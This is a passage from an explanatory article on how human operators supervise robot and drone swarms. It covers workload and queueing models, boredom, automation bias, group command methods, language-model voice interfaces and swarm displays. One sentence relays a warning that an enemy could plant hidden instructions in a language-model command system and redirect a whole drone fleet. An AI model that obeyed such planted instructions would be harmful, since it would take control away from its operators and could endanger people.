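In 1952 the British psychologist William Edmund Hick asked people to press a key that matched whichever of up to ten lamps lit up. They took longer when more lamps were in use, but each added lamp made less difference than the one before. Hick's law is often written as

reaction time = a + b × log₂(number of choices)

where a and b depend on the person and the task. Every doubling of the number of choices adds the same amount, b. If b is 0.15 seconds, an operator with 32 possible commands instead of 4 needs an extra 0.45 seconds.

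Even this difference can disappear with practice. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which well-trained people responded equally fast whatever the number of choices. The length of the command list therefore matters little for a swarm operator whose typical request takes 20 seconds. It matters more for a command the operator rarely uses but needs at once, such as stopping a drone about to hit a wall.

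### Why hearing can be free when sight is not

From about 1980, the psychologist Christopher Wickens developed multiple resource theory to explain why some pairs of tasks interfere more than others. Wickens proposed that people have several separate pools of mental capacity, and that two tasks interfere most when they draw on the same ones. The pools differ in four ways:

- sense: sight or hearing
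- type of information: spatial, such as a position, or verbal, such as a name
- stage: perceiving and thinking, or responding
- type of vision: sharp central vision for reading and recognising, or the wider view that guides movement

An operator watching a map cannot read a text message at the same time, because both need central vision. If a voice says "drone 31, low battery", the operator can keep watching the map. The message is also verbal, while following the drones is spatial, so it interferes less than a spoken description of a place, which the listener would have to picture. Similarly, an operator can often speak one command while drawing another by hand.

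Spoken warnings free the operator's eyes, but deciding what to do about drone 31 still competes with planning the rest of the search. Speech is also brief, so an operator who hears five warnings in a row has to keep them in working memory. Wickens later turned the theory into a calculation that adds the difficulty of two tasks to a penalty for each pool they share. Two hard tasks can therefore overload a person even if one uses the eyes and the other the ears.

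### How response time becomes a queue

An operator can solve only one complex problem at a time, so robots that need help at the same moment have to queue. Suppose each robot asks for help once every 30 minutes on average, and each request takes 20 seconds. Fifty robots then make 100 requests an hour, which take up 2,000 of the hour's 3,600 seconds. The operator is busy 56% of the time, but some requests still arrive while they are dealing with another. In the simplest model from queueing theory, the mean wait before the operator turns to a request is

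wait = busy fraction × service time / (1 − busy fraction)

For 50 robots, that is 0.556 × 20 / 0.444 = 25 seconds.

| Robots | Busy time | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56% | 25 s |
| 63 | 70% | 47 s |
| 80 | 89% | 160 s |
| 100 | over 100% | grows without end |

Increasing the number of robots from 50 to 80 makes the wait more than six times as long, because the operator has so little spare time that they can rarely clear a backlog before new requests arrive. Ninety robots would take up all of the operator's time, and 100 would require 111% of it.

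The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Requests arrive at random and independently of each other, at a steady average rate.
- The time per request also varies at random, with many short requests and a few long ones (an exponential distribution).
- One operator takes the requests in order, notices each one immediately and never slows down or takes a break.
- Every robot waits until the operator gets to it.
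- Robots that are already waiting do not reduce the rate of new requests.

If every request took exactly 20 seconds, the mean wait would be half as long. The last assumption fails in a real swarm, because a stuck robot doesn't ask for help again. Allowing for this reduces the wait with 80 robots to about 80 seconds. With 100 robots, the queue would level off at about 12 stuck robots, each waiting around four minutes. Other departures from the model make the wait longer. For example, a gust of wind or a jammed radio link can make 20 drones ask for help at once.

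In this example, an operator with 63 robots reaches the 70% threshold for busy time, which Cummings and Mitchell take from earlier studies. The formula has no sudden change at that point, so the queue alone does not explain why performance falls.

Part of the explanation may be that busy people notice less. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, found that vehicles waited longer to be noticed when their operator was busier. Adding this relation to a simulation made it match the experimental data better and improved its predictions for other teams. Busy time also tends to understate the load, because researchers often count the time people spend working the controls but not the time they spend watching. 70% is therefore better used as a warning level than as an exact limit.

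### When the swarm changes size

The number of drones can change during a mission as some fail and others join. Hunt and colleagues designed their flock experiment, published in July 2026, to test how such changes affect workload. They recruited participants online in Britain and the United States. Each person in the small-change group saw about 100 clips, and each person in the large-change group saw about 75. They ordered the clips so that every change in flock size came up equally often.

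The researchers expected workload to stay high after a flock of drones shrank, as if some of the earlier effort carried over, and they expected people to cope better with a flock that grew gradually. When the flock changed by two drones, the ratings supported both hypotheses. When it changed by four, they supported the one about growth more than the one about shrinking. The evidence for gradual growth is indirect, though, because no one compared a gradual increase with a single jump to the same size, and participants seldom said that small increases were easier.

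Hunt and colleagues changed the wording of the remaining hypothesis, which concerned large jumps in flock size. In the main text of the April preprint, they predicted that larger jumps would push workload further from its usual level for that flock size. The ratings moved closer to that level instead. In the published paper, they predicted this result, describing it as a mental "reset" that cancels the effects of the previous flock. The preprint's abstract had already described the hypothesis this way, and both versions report it as supported. Some participants described large jumps as stressful, and ratings of surprise averaged 2.3 out of 5 for increases and 1.9 for decreases, but feeling startled does not by itself show that workload was reset.

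A simpler explanation may be that people who rate one clip after another tend to repeat their last rating unless the difference is obvious. They would then rate a flock too high just after it shrank by two drones and too low just after it grew by two, even if no effort carried over. Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers add drones in small steps and remove them in large ones. That advice needs testing with operators who also give commands.

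Workload does not always rise with swarm size. Pendleton (2013), in *Human-Swarm Interaction*, found that workload stayed stable as the swarm grew when the operator influenced the whole group through a few inputs, although workload also depended on the style of interaction. Hunt and colleagues' viewers had to watch for the loss of any single drone, so each added drone was one more to monitor.

### Too little to do

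With better automation, robots make fewer requests, and the operator may spend hours waiting for something to happen. Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiment on long watches for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s. People watched a pointer that moved round a blank dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed more of the double jumps as the two-hour watch went on, and much of the decline in detection came within the first half-hour.

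In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues quote a Predator drone pilot who described 90% of the job as "sheer boredom". In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), people supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours and had to act only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time.

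Distraction did not always hurt the operators' results. The best performer paid attention most of the time, but the runner-up scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the experiment. The runner-up checked the screen at regular intervals and so noticed when the automation needed help. Four of the five top performers were distracted more than a third of the time. However, checking every few minutes works only if problems can wait that long.

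Other people responded to boredom by making work for themselves. Mkrtchyan and colleagues had nine students supervise four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions. The task required work 2.1% of the time, but the students were busy 14.6% of the time, partly because they kept changing search areas unnecessarily. In *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control* (2010), a thesis from the same MIT laboratory, Hart found that busier operators were better at finding and destroying targets but interfered with the software that tracked those targets.

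Mkrtchyan and colleagues also tested whether sound could bring people's attention back. In one of the two sessions, chimes in the students' headphones reminded them to look at the screen. The chimes made no significant difference to attention or performance. Some students could not understand why they heard them while already at work, which suggests that a sound should tell the operator something specific. The chimes may have helped the most distracted student, who did better than average in the session with chimes and worse than average in the one without. The students were unusually attentive, spending only 12% of their time distracted, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who are distracted more often.

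### Approving decisions at speed

An operator who sees software make the right choice hundreds of times will start to rely on it. Researchers distinguish complacency (watching the software less closely) from automation bias (accepting what it proposes despite evidence that it is wrong). Some reliance is sensible, because nobody can check everything 50 drones do. It becomes over-reliance when the operator stops looking for the software's mistakes. Cummings and Mitchell warn that this is most dangerous in unfamiliar situations, where the operator may not understand enough to tell whether the software is working.

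Rules for human control of a swarm commonly either require the operator to approve each decision or only let the operator veto decisions within a time limit. When the operator is overloaded, drones that need approval have to wait, while drones under a veto rule act without any human check. The superactive version in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment used a veto rule.

Suppose each 20-second request in the queue example is a drone's plan to land beside an injured person, and the drone lands after 30 seconds unless the operator objects. If the operator checks the plans in order, the same model predicts that they will finish about half the checks in time with 50 drones, and about 15% with 80. With 50 drones, an operator who spends 5 seconds on each plan instead of 20 can meet almost every deadline and is busy only 14% of the time. The records would then show a prompt human decision on nearly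 every landing, even though the operator might have done little more than glance at each plan.

The software's mistakes are harder to catch when they are rare. If one plan in 200 is wrong, an operator of 50 drones sees about one bad plan every two hours. They have only seconds to spot it, after a long run of plans they were right to approve.

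## Commanding a group instead of each robot

An operator can get around some limits of attention by giving fewer orders. In the town search, if each order takes 30 seconds, sending 50 drones to separate streets takes 25 minutes. Drawing one boundary around the old town takes a few seconds, whether 5 or 500 drones will search it.

### How the operator's effort grows

Kolling and colleagues describe this difference with a notation from computer science, in which *n* is the number of robots:

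- O(1), constant effort: one command serves the whole swarm, however large it is.
- O(*n*), proportional effort: each robot needs its own attention, so twice as many robots mean twice as much work. The fan-out model describes this case.
- O(> *n*), effort that grows faster than the number of robots: the operator has to coordinate the robots with one another.

Their example of the last case is an operator controlling a group of robots that push a box. Each time the operator moves one robot, the others may need a correction too. If the drones in the town search could not avoid each other, the operator would have to watch for collisions between any two of them. Five drones form 10 pairs and 50 form 1,225, so ten times as many drones would bring more than 100 times as many possible collisions.

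The notation describes how effort grows as robots are added, but it doesn't give the total effort. A group command that takes two minutes to work out saves no time with four drones that each need a 30-second order, but it saves 23 minutes with 50 drones.

If the operator splits the swarm into *k* groups that don't interfere with each other, the operator's work grows with *k*, and the fan-out formulas apply to groups instead of robots. An operator who assigns a group of ten drones to each of five districts gives five orders. But robots that follow local rules may react to any neighbour, including one from another group. Two groups that meet over the market square could slow each other down or mix, and the operator would then have to separate them. Kolling and colleagues expect most operators of complex missions to face this problem, but found little research on it.

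### Five ways to direct a swarm

The simplest method is for the operator to choose a behaviour from a list, such as spreading out, gathering or moving in one direction. Each robot then follows the rule for that behaviour and deals with obstacles and neighbours itself. The command is short and the operator sends it only once, so it works over a poor radio link. In a foraging task that Kolling and colleagues review, untrained people did better when they chose from seven behaviours than when they placed beacons that triggered the same behaviours. However, the method is coarse. If two drones are hovering over an injured person, an order to spread out reaches them too, unless the operator first takes the time to exclude them.

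With parameter setting, the operator keeps the rule and changes the numbers in it. In a well-known model of animal groups, each of the three flocking rules applies to neighbours within a certain distance. Changing these distances can turn a loose cluster into a rotating ring or a flock. The result also depends on how the group was moving before, which makes it hard to predict. Doubling the spacing to cover more ground may cause some drones to lose contact with the rest. Engineers mostly set such numbers before launch, and Kolling and colleagues found no detailed user studies of operators changing them during a mission.

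An operator can also steer one or a few leader robots and let their movement spread through the swarm. This helps when no behaviour on the list fits. In a small study of a search for radiation sources, swarms with a person steering one robot did significantly better than fully autonomous ones. Neighbouring robots can recognise the leader and copy its heading, or treat it like any other robot, so that it gradually shifts the group's average heading. Operators had better control with recognisable leaders, but the slower method worked better when the robots' sensors made large errors. Continuous steering needs a fast link and nearly all of the operator's attention.

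Some interfaces let the operator steer the whole group directly instead of through a leader. In *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (2026), 14 people steered a simulated swarm with upper-body movements and with a transmitter. They finished 19.4% faster using body movements, but found this more physically demanding.

An operator can command a group by marking areas on the map with virtual beacons. Any robot that comes near a beacon responds to it, even if it arrives ten minutes later. The idea comes from the scent trails of ants. The operator's effort depends on the size of the area, not the number of robots, and one simulation used such marks to control up to 50,000 robots. It is difficult to decide how strongly the robots should respond.

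Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, simulated 100 robots that chose a new base the way honeybees choose a nest. Scouts explored, then returned to the hub to advertise the sites they had found, advertising good sites for longer. In eight of ten test environments, 58% to 99.5% of the robots settled on the best site. In the other two, only 9% and 3% did, because an acceptable site was near the hub and the best one was farther away, near traps and obstacles. An operator who knew about the better site could have helped by marking it with a beacon. But if a beacon is too strong, the robots search only around it and miss better places elsewhere, and if it is too weak, they may settle in an area that only the operator knows to be dangerous.

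*Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) compared two beacon strengths in a similar simulation. The weak beacon had an 80% chance of attracting an exploring robot that came within its radius. The strong one also sent out some of the robots waiting at the hub, and these ignored every site outside the marked circle. When the operator had false information and kept marking a poor site, the strong beacon could make the swarm choose it. With the weak beacon, the swarm still chose the best site more often. In another test, the operator marked a good site without knowing that traps surrounded it. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots with the weak beacon and at least 80% with the strong one.

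The operator in these runs was a program that never revised its commands. A person who saw robots disappearing might have moved the beacon, so the losses show how much damage a strong command can do when nobody corrects it.

A tactic combines several of these methods into a ready-made group behaviour. The operator starts it with a command that sets a few parameters, such as "survey this building with eight drones". The software picks drones with enough battery, gives each a side of the building, plans the routes and replaces any drone that fails. Operators in US field trials with about 100 robots chose tactics from a menu. A tactic can fail when the situation differs from what its designers expected, for instance if half the building has collapsed. It can also surprise the operator by taking a drone from another job.

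### Giving the swarm time to settle

The fan-out model assumes that a robot does worse the longer its operator neglects it. A swarm can do better when left alone for a while, because its members need time to finish reacting to the last command and to each other. Researchers call this neglect benevolence.

A single drone shows why waiting to give a command sometimes helps. Suppose the drone's speed in metres per second is always a tenth of the remaining distance in metres, so it slows down as it approaches its goal. Just after it sets off for a point 100 metres away, the operator decides it should stop at 50 metres. If the operator redirects it immediately, it slows down for the nearer goal and takes about 39 seconds to get within a metre of it. If the operator waits 7 seconds, the drone is already at the 50-metre mark and only has to stop, assuming it can do so at once. In a swarm, the drones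 pass their new positions at different times, so the best moment for the command is a compromise that is hard to judge by eye.

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of systems that follow linear equations, and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment for input. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people can learn to time their input close to that moment. A display that shows how closely the robots agree with each other can help.

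An earlier experiment, reported in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), examined what happens when people controlling a swarm have to wait. In it, 21 people guided 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre field with 40 hidden targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so it was important to keep the swarm together.

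The operators mainly gave headings. Each robot misjudged the heading a little, then corrected itself by averaging with its neighbours every two seconds. Each new heading brought the errors back. Operators could also tell the robots to restore their spacing, but doing this too early disturbed the averaging.

Everyone did the task under three conditions: with no delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where each robot would be. Connectivity in the table measures how well the robots' network holds together.

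| | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

The delay made people wait to see what a command had done before giving another, so the swarm held together better. However, people found fewer targets than they did without the delay. The predictive display recovered most of that loss.

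The experiment therefore supports the claim that frequent commands break up a swarm, but it doesn't show that waiting gets more done, because the delay itself harmed performance and the comparison can't separate that harm from the effect of waiting. However, Kolling and colleagues report that operators who gave frequent commands in this kind of search performed worse than those who let the swarm adjust. How long to wait depends on the command. An operator should let a flock finish turning before giving it another heading, but should not wait to stop a drone about to hit a wall.

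### Span and persistence

How long a command takes to work also depends on how many robots it reaches. In *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction*, Brown, Goodrich and colleagues (2016) use "span" for the number of robots the operator influences and "persistence" for how long that influence lasts. An operator can change the group quickly by influencing every robot, but an operator who reaches only a few must influence them for longer and may never succeed.

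In a test, eight people steered flocks of 100 simulated robots by moving a point with a mouse. Only some robots in each flock responded to the point, and those robots also kept responding to their neighbours. People turned the flock at an average of 4.9 degrees per second when 70 robots responded to the point and 3.0 degrees per second when 40 did. At those rates, a 45-degree turn takes about 9 seconds with 70 robots responding and 15 seconds with 40.

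Other forms of influence were harder to balance. When the operator steered a "predator" that repelled the other robots, they fled out of its reach, so it affected each of them only briefly and tended to break up the swarm. A leader that attracted the others kept gaining influence because robots that came near stayed with it. This was useful for leading a flock, but it eventually turned a rotating ring into a flock that followed the leader. Robots that responded to both the operator and their neighbours avoided both problems.

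Brown and colleagues then tested whether one person could manage several flocks. Thirty-three people tried to keep four flocks of 100 robots on separate headings that kept changing. They could see only one flock at a time. The researchers predicted the number of flocks from a fan-out formula that includes observation time (OT), the time the operator needs to work out where a flock is going:

FO = NT / (IT + OT) + 1

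In the easiest condition, a flock stayed close enough to its heading for about 19.25 seconds without attention, and observing and correcting it took about 5.5 seconds. The formula gives 4.5 flocks, which the researchers rounded down to 4. They counted a flock as under control if it was within 5 degrees of the right heading at least half the time.

| Robots that responded | Robots visible | Time on course without attention | Predicted flocks | Measured flocks | Workload score |
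|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 19 s | 4 | 2.93 | 220 |
| 70 | 20 | 6 s | 2 | 1.72 | 254 |
| 40 | 2 | 19 s | 2 | 1.48 | 286 |
| 40 | 2 | 6 s | 1 | 0.51 | 324 |

The formula correctly predicted which conditions would be easiest and hardest, but it overestimated how well people would do every time. In the two middle conditions, people controlled about the same number of flocks, but they reported a higher workload when fewer robots responded and fewer were visible. The experiment changed both numbers together, so it can't show which mattered more.

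One person was directing 2.93 flocks of 100 robots, or almost 300 robots in total. The number is so high because the operator had to deal only with the direction of each flock and didn't have to notice faults in individual robots, such as a broken camera. Brown and colleagues also report that they tried to turn the trade-off between span and persistence into a formal theory, but the results were inconclusive, so a designer still has to find the right balance by testing.

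A wide span also carries the risk that Ashcraft and colleagues found with strong beacons. When more robots respond to the operator, a correct command works faster, but a mistaken one affects more robots.

### From a sentence to a plan

All these methods require the operator to learn the system's own commands. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, can accept ordinary words instead. The operator of the town search might say, "Send four drones to search the streets around the school, stay below 40 metres, and leave team red where it is."

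A speech recogniser first turns the spoken order into text. The language model then picks out the task (search), the place (the streets around the school), the number of drones and the two constraints, and writes them in a fixed format that other software can read. Depending on the system, either the model or conventional planning software chooses the four drones. Conventional software then plans the routes. The system also checks for missing information and impossible orders, and the operator may have to confirm the plan before the drones move.

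Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, use a model small enough to run on a local computer. It reduces each command to an action, a target, any further details and a confidence value between 0 and 1. There are 13 possible actions, such as "survey", "land" and "abort", and the target must be one of five drones, one of three teams or all the drones. If the recogniser has written "drone too", the model corrects it to "drone two" and lowers the confidence by at least 0.1. Fixed rules then determine what happens:

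- If the drone cannot carry out the action in its present state, such as landing when it is already on the ground, the system rejects the command.
- If the target is missing or several drones fit, it asks which one the operator means.
- If confidence is low, it asks the operator to repeat the command. If confidence is moderate, it asks for confirmation.
- If the action is critical, such as aborting the mission, it asks for confirmation even when confidence is high.

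The researchers tested the recogniser and the model on 10,000 artificial commands, spoken by synthetic voices with 11 accents. Correcting sound-alike words raised the share of commands for which the system got both the action and the target right from 50.6% to 70.5% with clean sound, and from 42.5% to 62.9% with background noise. It also reduced the rate of critical commands executed by mistake from 32% to 7.4% with clean sound, and from 41.4% to 15.3% with noise.

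The test was deliberately hard. 15% of commands left out the target, and some of the synthetic speech was difficult even for people to understand. The test also had no operator to answer the confirmation questions, so the results don't show how many of the dangerous errors a person would have caught.

The model also made errors unrelated to sound. In this system, "abort" makes a drone return or land, while "suspend" makes it hover. The model sometimes confused the two when the command was something like "stop what you are doing", which could make a drone flying over a river land in the water.

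### Errors that pass the checks

A plan can be correctly formed and still be wrong. In *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026) followed commands through a system with 20 simulated ground robots. The language model could combine four kinds of action, in sequence or in parallel: moving robots to goals, creating a formation, dissolving it, and doing nothing. Software then checked the plan's format, corrected some conflicts between robots and planned the paths.

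When the operator asked for cargo to be moved from one room to another, some plans sent two robots to pick it up, and both assignments were correctly formatted. The researchers added a rule that keeps the robot with a delivery to make and removes the other. Another rule moves two robots' goals slightly apart if both are delivering to the same point.

Other errors reached the robots. When an operator repeated a request for a column, with robots one behind the other, the model produced positions for a side-by-side line, and the robots formed it. The mistake had consequences only when the path planner could find no route for the group's next move. In open ground, the robots might have set off in the wrong formation.

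In another run, the system replanned a move and dropped one robot from the list. The path-planning software then reported that all robots had arrived, which was true only of those on the new list. The operator had also ordered the dropped robot to move, but it never left its starting position. Tuzov and colleagues therefore recommend that a system show separately which robots the operator requested, which the plan includes, which it skipped and which arrived.

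They also tested nine model configurations on 44 commands, running each command five times. Without a required output format, 70% to 93% of the answers passed. Requiring one helped some models slightly but made others much worse, and one fell from 87% to 19%. A wrong plan could still pass, since one test checked which robots would move and how many goals they had, but not whether the goals were in the right place.

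The test did not include the strongest language models of late 2026, which would probably make fewer mistakes. The checks are still necessary with better models, because an ambiguous order can have more than one reasonable reading.

Other systems also perform worse as instructions become less precise. *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2026) combines language models with a classical planner, a program that searches for a valid sequence of actions. The system succeeded on 95% of compound tasks, 84% of complex ones and 60% of vague ones. The last figure is the most relevant to an operator in a hurry, who may well give vague orders.

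Success rates can be high when the task is narrow. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), one instruction sent several simulated drones to search for an incident, and they located it in 95.7% of 255 missions. *MultiUAV-Plat* (2026) tests models more broadly, with 1,500 tasks in which the model has incomplete information and hidden checks score the result. Repeated tests are important because the same instruction can produce different swarm behaviour each time, as *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) points out.

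### Does plain language save time?

There is little direct evidence that it does. Tuzov and colleagues timed a mission with five tasks. The robots took an average of 204 simulated seconds with a fixed script, and 252 and 260 with plans from two language models. The models also needed an average of 9.5 and 31.6 seconds of real time to do their part of the work. The script had an advantage because someone had already made its assignments, and the researchers did not measure how long that took. Every run in this comparison finished all five tasks, but two of them replaced earlier runs that had stopped with one task undone.

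User studies are also limited. In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 60 people with professional experience of drones or robots watched clips of completed tasks but did not control the drones. One group compared a language-model system with a conventional control interface and preferred the language model in three of four categories of task. The system responded more slowly than manual control. *SwarmChat* (2025), which combines language with other inputs for directing a swarm, leaves large user studies to future work. *UAV-SwarmAgent* does too, and its planned studies would measure planning time, workload and how well people detect errors.

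The time an operator is likely to save by giving orders in plain language depends on the method it replaces. If the operator speaks for 10 seconds, waits 30 for the plan and checks it for 20, the order takes a minute. That is much faster than giving 50 drones separate orders, which would take 25 minutes, but slower than drawing a boundary on a map. Speech should help most with orders that combine several tasks and conditions, which would otherwise take many menu choices. The operator can also keep looking at the map until they have to check the plan.

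### The Orchestrator challenge

On 13 January 2026, the US military launched a prize challenge for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that would turn a commander's intent, stated in plain language, into instructions for many kinds of uncrewed vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, runs the challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Its announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), lists up to $100 million in awards.

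Commanders should be able to give orders by voice, text or touch. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then head of the warfare group, wanted them to command by stating effects, constraints, timing and priorities, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". He also said the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. Companies compete in rounds of increasing difficulty, and those that fail a round drop out. Those that succeed can move straight to further contracts.

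TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* (2026) described a six-month contest whose competitors, according to Bloomberg, included SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI. Richman's *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms* (2026) reported that Google was chosen to advance but withdrew after an internal audit.

On 19 November 2026, the Department of War announced that the programme had moved forward, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Evaluators have tested the entries live and considered whether they reduce the operator's workload. The department plans to publish the results when the competition ends, ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* (2026) reports, so no public figures yet support the official claim that the software cuts workload.

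Parts of the idea already exist. Strachan (2026), in *Team Players*, mentions Anura, a commercial product that lets people assign tasks to uncrewed vehicles by voice, and Lattice, which combines sensor data and accepts high-level tasks. He also warns that language models tend to fill gaps in an order with assumptions, and that an enemy could feed them hidden instructions. If the system accepted a false order, the enemy could redirect the whole fleet.

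### Speed against misunderstanding

A mistaken group command affects every robot in the group. If one order in 20 is wrong, an operator who gives 50 drones separate orders will misdirect an average of 2.5 drones. Giving all 50 a single order produces the same average, but the operator will usually misdirect none and one time in 20 will misdirect them all. A whole swarm flying the wrong way is easier to notice than one stray drone, but it can also do more harm before anyone stops it.

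Confirmation helps only if the operator can see the mistake in what the system shows them. If the system reads back "search around the school, below 40 metres", the operator could notice a wrong place name, but not that the software has taken "around the school" to mean the playground without the streets behind it. A map of the search area and the chosen drones would show that mistake. For the same reason, the system should point out any constraint it has added, dropped or guessed.

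When robots follow local rules, the operator may not foresee the effects of even a correct plan. For example, the operator could approve an order to double the spacing between robots without realizing that the swarm will split behind a hill. A simulation of the next minute could show the split if it included the hill and the limits of the radios. The simpler predictive display in Walker and colleagues' experiment only extended each robot's current course in a straight line.

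Each check also uses some of the time that the group command saved, and an operator who has to confirm every order will soon confirm without reading. It therefore makes sense to require confirmation only for orders that are hard to undo, such as landing, and to let the operator correct a mistaken search area after the drones have set off. An emergency stop shouldn't depend on a language model. Pressing a button that always makes the drones hover is faster than typing or speaking a command, and the software cannot mistake it for an order to land.

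## Showing the operator what the swarm is doing

After giving a group command, the operator has to check that the swarm is carrying it out. If the map of the town search shows all 50 drones with their numbers, battery levels and routes, the labels overlap and a drone in trouble is hard to find. A single shaded area marked "searching" is easier to read, but it doesn't show when one of the drones has stopped working.

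*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) lists what an operator needs to know to bring a simulated swarm to a target. Some items are plain facts, such as where the active robots are and how much time is left. Others combine many facts, such as how many robots are near the target and which region holds most of them. If the display showed one icon per robot, the operator would have to count icons to work out the second kind of item.

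| Display | Question it answers well | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| One icon per robot | Where is drone 31, and where is it heading? | How the group as a whole is doing |
| Outline around the group | How far does the swarm reach? | A gap in the middle, or a failed robot inside the outline |
| Summary of state | How many robots are searching, returning or waiting? | Which robots they are |
| Alert | Which robot needs help now? | Any problem that no alert covers |
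| Predicted motion | Where will the robots be in 20 seconds? | Any change since the last report |

An average can easily hide one failing robot. If 49 drones have 80% of their battery left and one has 5%, the average is 78.5%, which looks healthy. Showing the lowest value next to the average would reveal the problem without adding 50 numbers to the map.

Alerts also add up. If each of 50 drones raises one false alarm an hour, the operator gets one every 72 seconds.

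### One icon for 200 robots

*Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) compared a display that showed every robot with one that showed only groups. One person supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group had to find the best of several sites, move there and then choose again. The operator could ask a group to investigate a site, abandon one, or settle on one that at least 30% of its drones already supported.

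The first display showed every drone as a dot, coloured by whether it was still exploring, favoured a site or had committed to one. The second showed each group as a single icon divided into four quarters, one for each state, and a quarter grew brighter as more drones entered that state. In both displays, operators could open a window for details.

Roundtree and colleagues analysed results from 28 people for each display. The available sites were worth from 67 to 100, and people using the dots ended up with sites worth 90.3 on average. Those using the icons did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. Taking all their measures together, the researchers conclude that the icons improved performance and reduced the differences between people of different abilities.

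The two groups came from different universities and took part in separate experiments, so some of the difference in results may come from differences between the participants. The task also suited the icons, because a group of 200 can lose several drones and still choose the right site. The experiment doesn't show whether an operator using icons would find a single drone with a broken camera.

Roundtree and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results on whether it is better to display the swarm as a group or as individual robots. People did worse with group displays when they had to send a swarm somewhere while avoiding an area. They did as well or better with them when they had to recognise the swarm's structure, or when the capacity of the radio link varied. The last result makes sense, because an ellipse around a swarm of any size takes only five numbers to draw, while the positions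 of 50 drones on a flat map take 100.

A designer can also show each robot individually but filter the information displayed about it. Butters, Jonasson and Pawar (2021), in *Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision*, had 26 people direct nine robots in virtual reality. Filtering by type of information made no significant difference, and people disliked a filter that hid details of distant robots. The researchers suspect the task didn't produce enough information to overwhelm anyone, so filters might still help with 50 robots. But a distance filter would be risky in the town search, because the drone in trouble may be on the far side of town.

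### FleetScape: a model table in a headset

FleetScape, the headset display for building inspection, combines several of these methods. Its main part is a "sandtable", a three-dimensional model of the site that appears in front of the pilot, who can rotate it and zoom in. The model shows safety boundaries around the buildings, the drones' planned paths, the points they have yet to inspect, and the surfaces they have scanned. It shows the selected drone in detail, with its heading and the area its camera covers, and the others as simple markers.

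Xu and colleagues first tried the sandtable alone, but pilots also wanted a stable overview. The final version adds a flat map, a status board that lists every drone in text, and alerts in the corner of the pilot's view. It also plays sounds for warnings, finished surfaces and landings. An early version zoomed in on any drone the pilot selected and followed it. Pilots said this made them lose track of the rest of the mission, so the researchers made the zoom gentler.

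Each of the six pilots did one session with each of the three fleet sizes, and each session had three SAGAT freezes. The display was the same in every session, so the test shows how awareness changed with fleet size, but not whether the sandtable is better than an ordinary screen.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which buildings have drones working on them? (1 is perfect) | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
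| How many buildings have finished surfaces? (1 is perfect) | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Which building will be finished next? (1 is perfect) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Answers about the mission as a whole held up better than those about the state of the drones. Xu and colleagues think the scores in the first row rose because the scanned surfaces on the sandtable helped pilots see where work was going on.

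Guessing could also explain them. With 15 drones and only five buildings, "all of them" is a good guess even for a pilot who has lost track. The score was the overlap between the pilot's answer and the truth, so this guess would score 0.8 if drones were working on four of the five buildings.

Xu and colleagues don't report the number of collisions or missed warnings, so the effect on errors is unknown. GPS failures also became more frequent as the fleet grew, which gave pilots of larger fleets more problems to remember.

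In interviews, the pilots said they mostly used the sandtable to follow progress and the status board to deal with alerts. One pilot switched off the scanned surfaces to reduce clutter, and another confused them with the inspection points. When drones flew close together, some pilots struggled to select a moving one on the sandtable and used the status board instead. Two suggested grouping the drones, for example by building, so that they could monitor and command each group as a unit. Xu and colleagues also recommend ranking alerts, so that a drone with both a low battery and no GPS comes before one with a minor fault.

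### A vest that points to hazards

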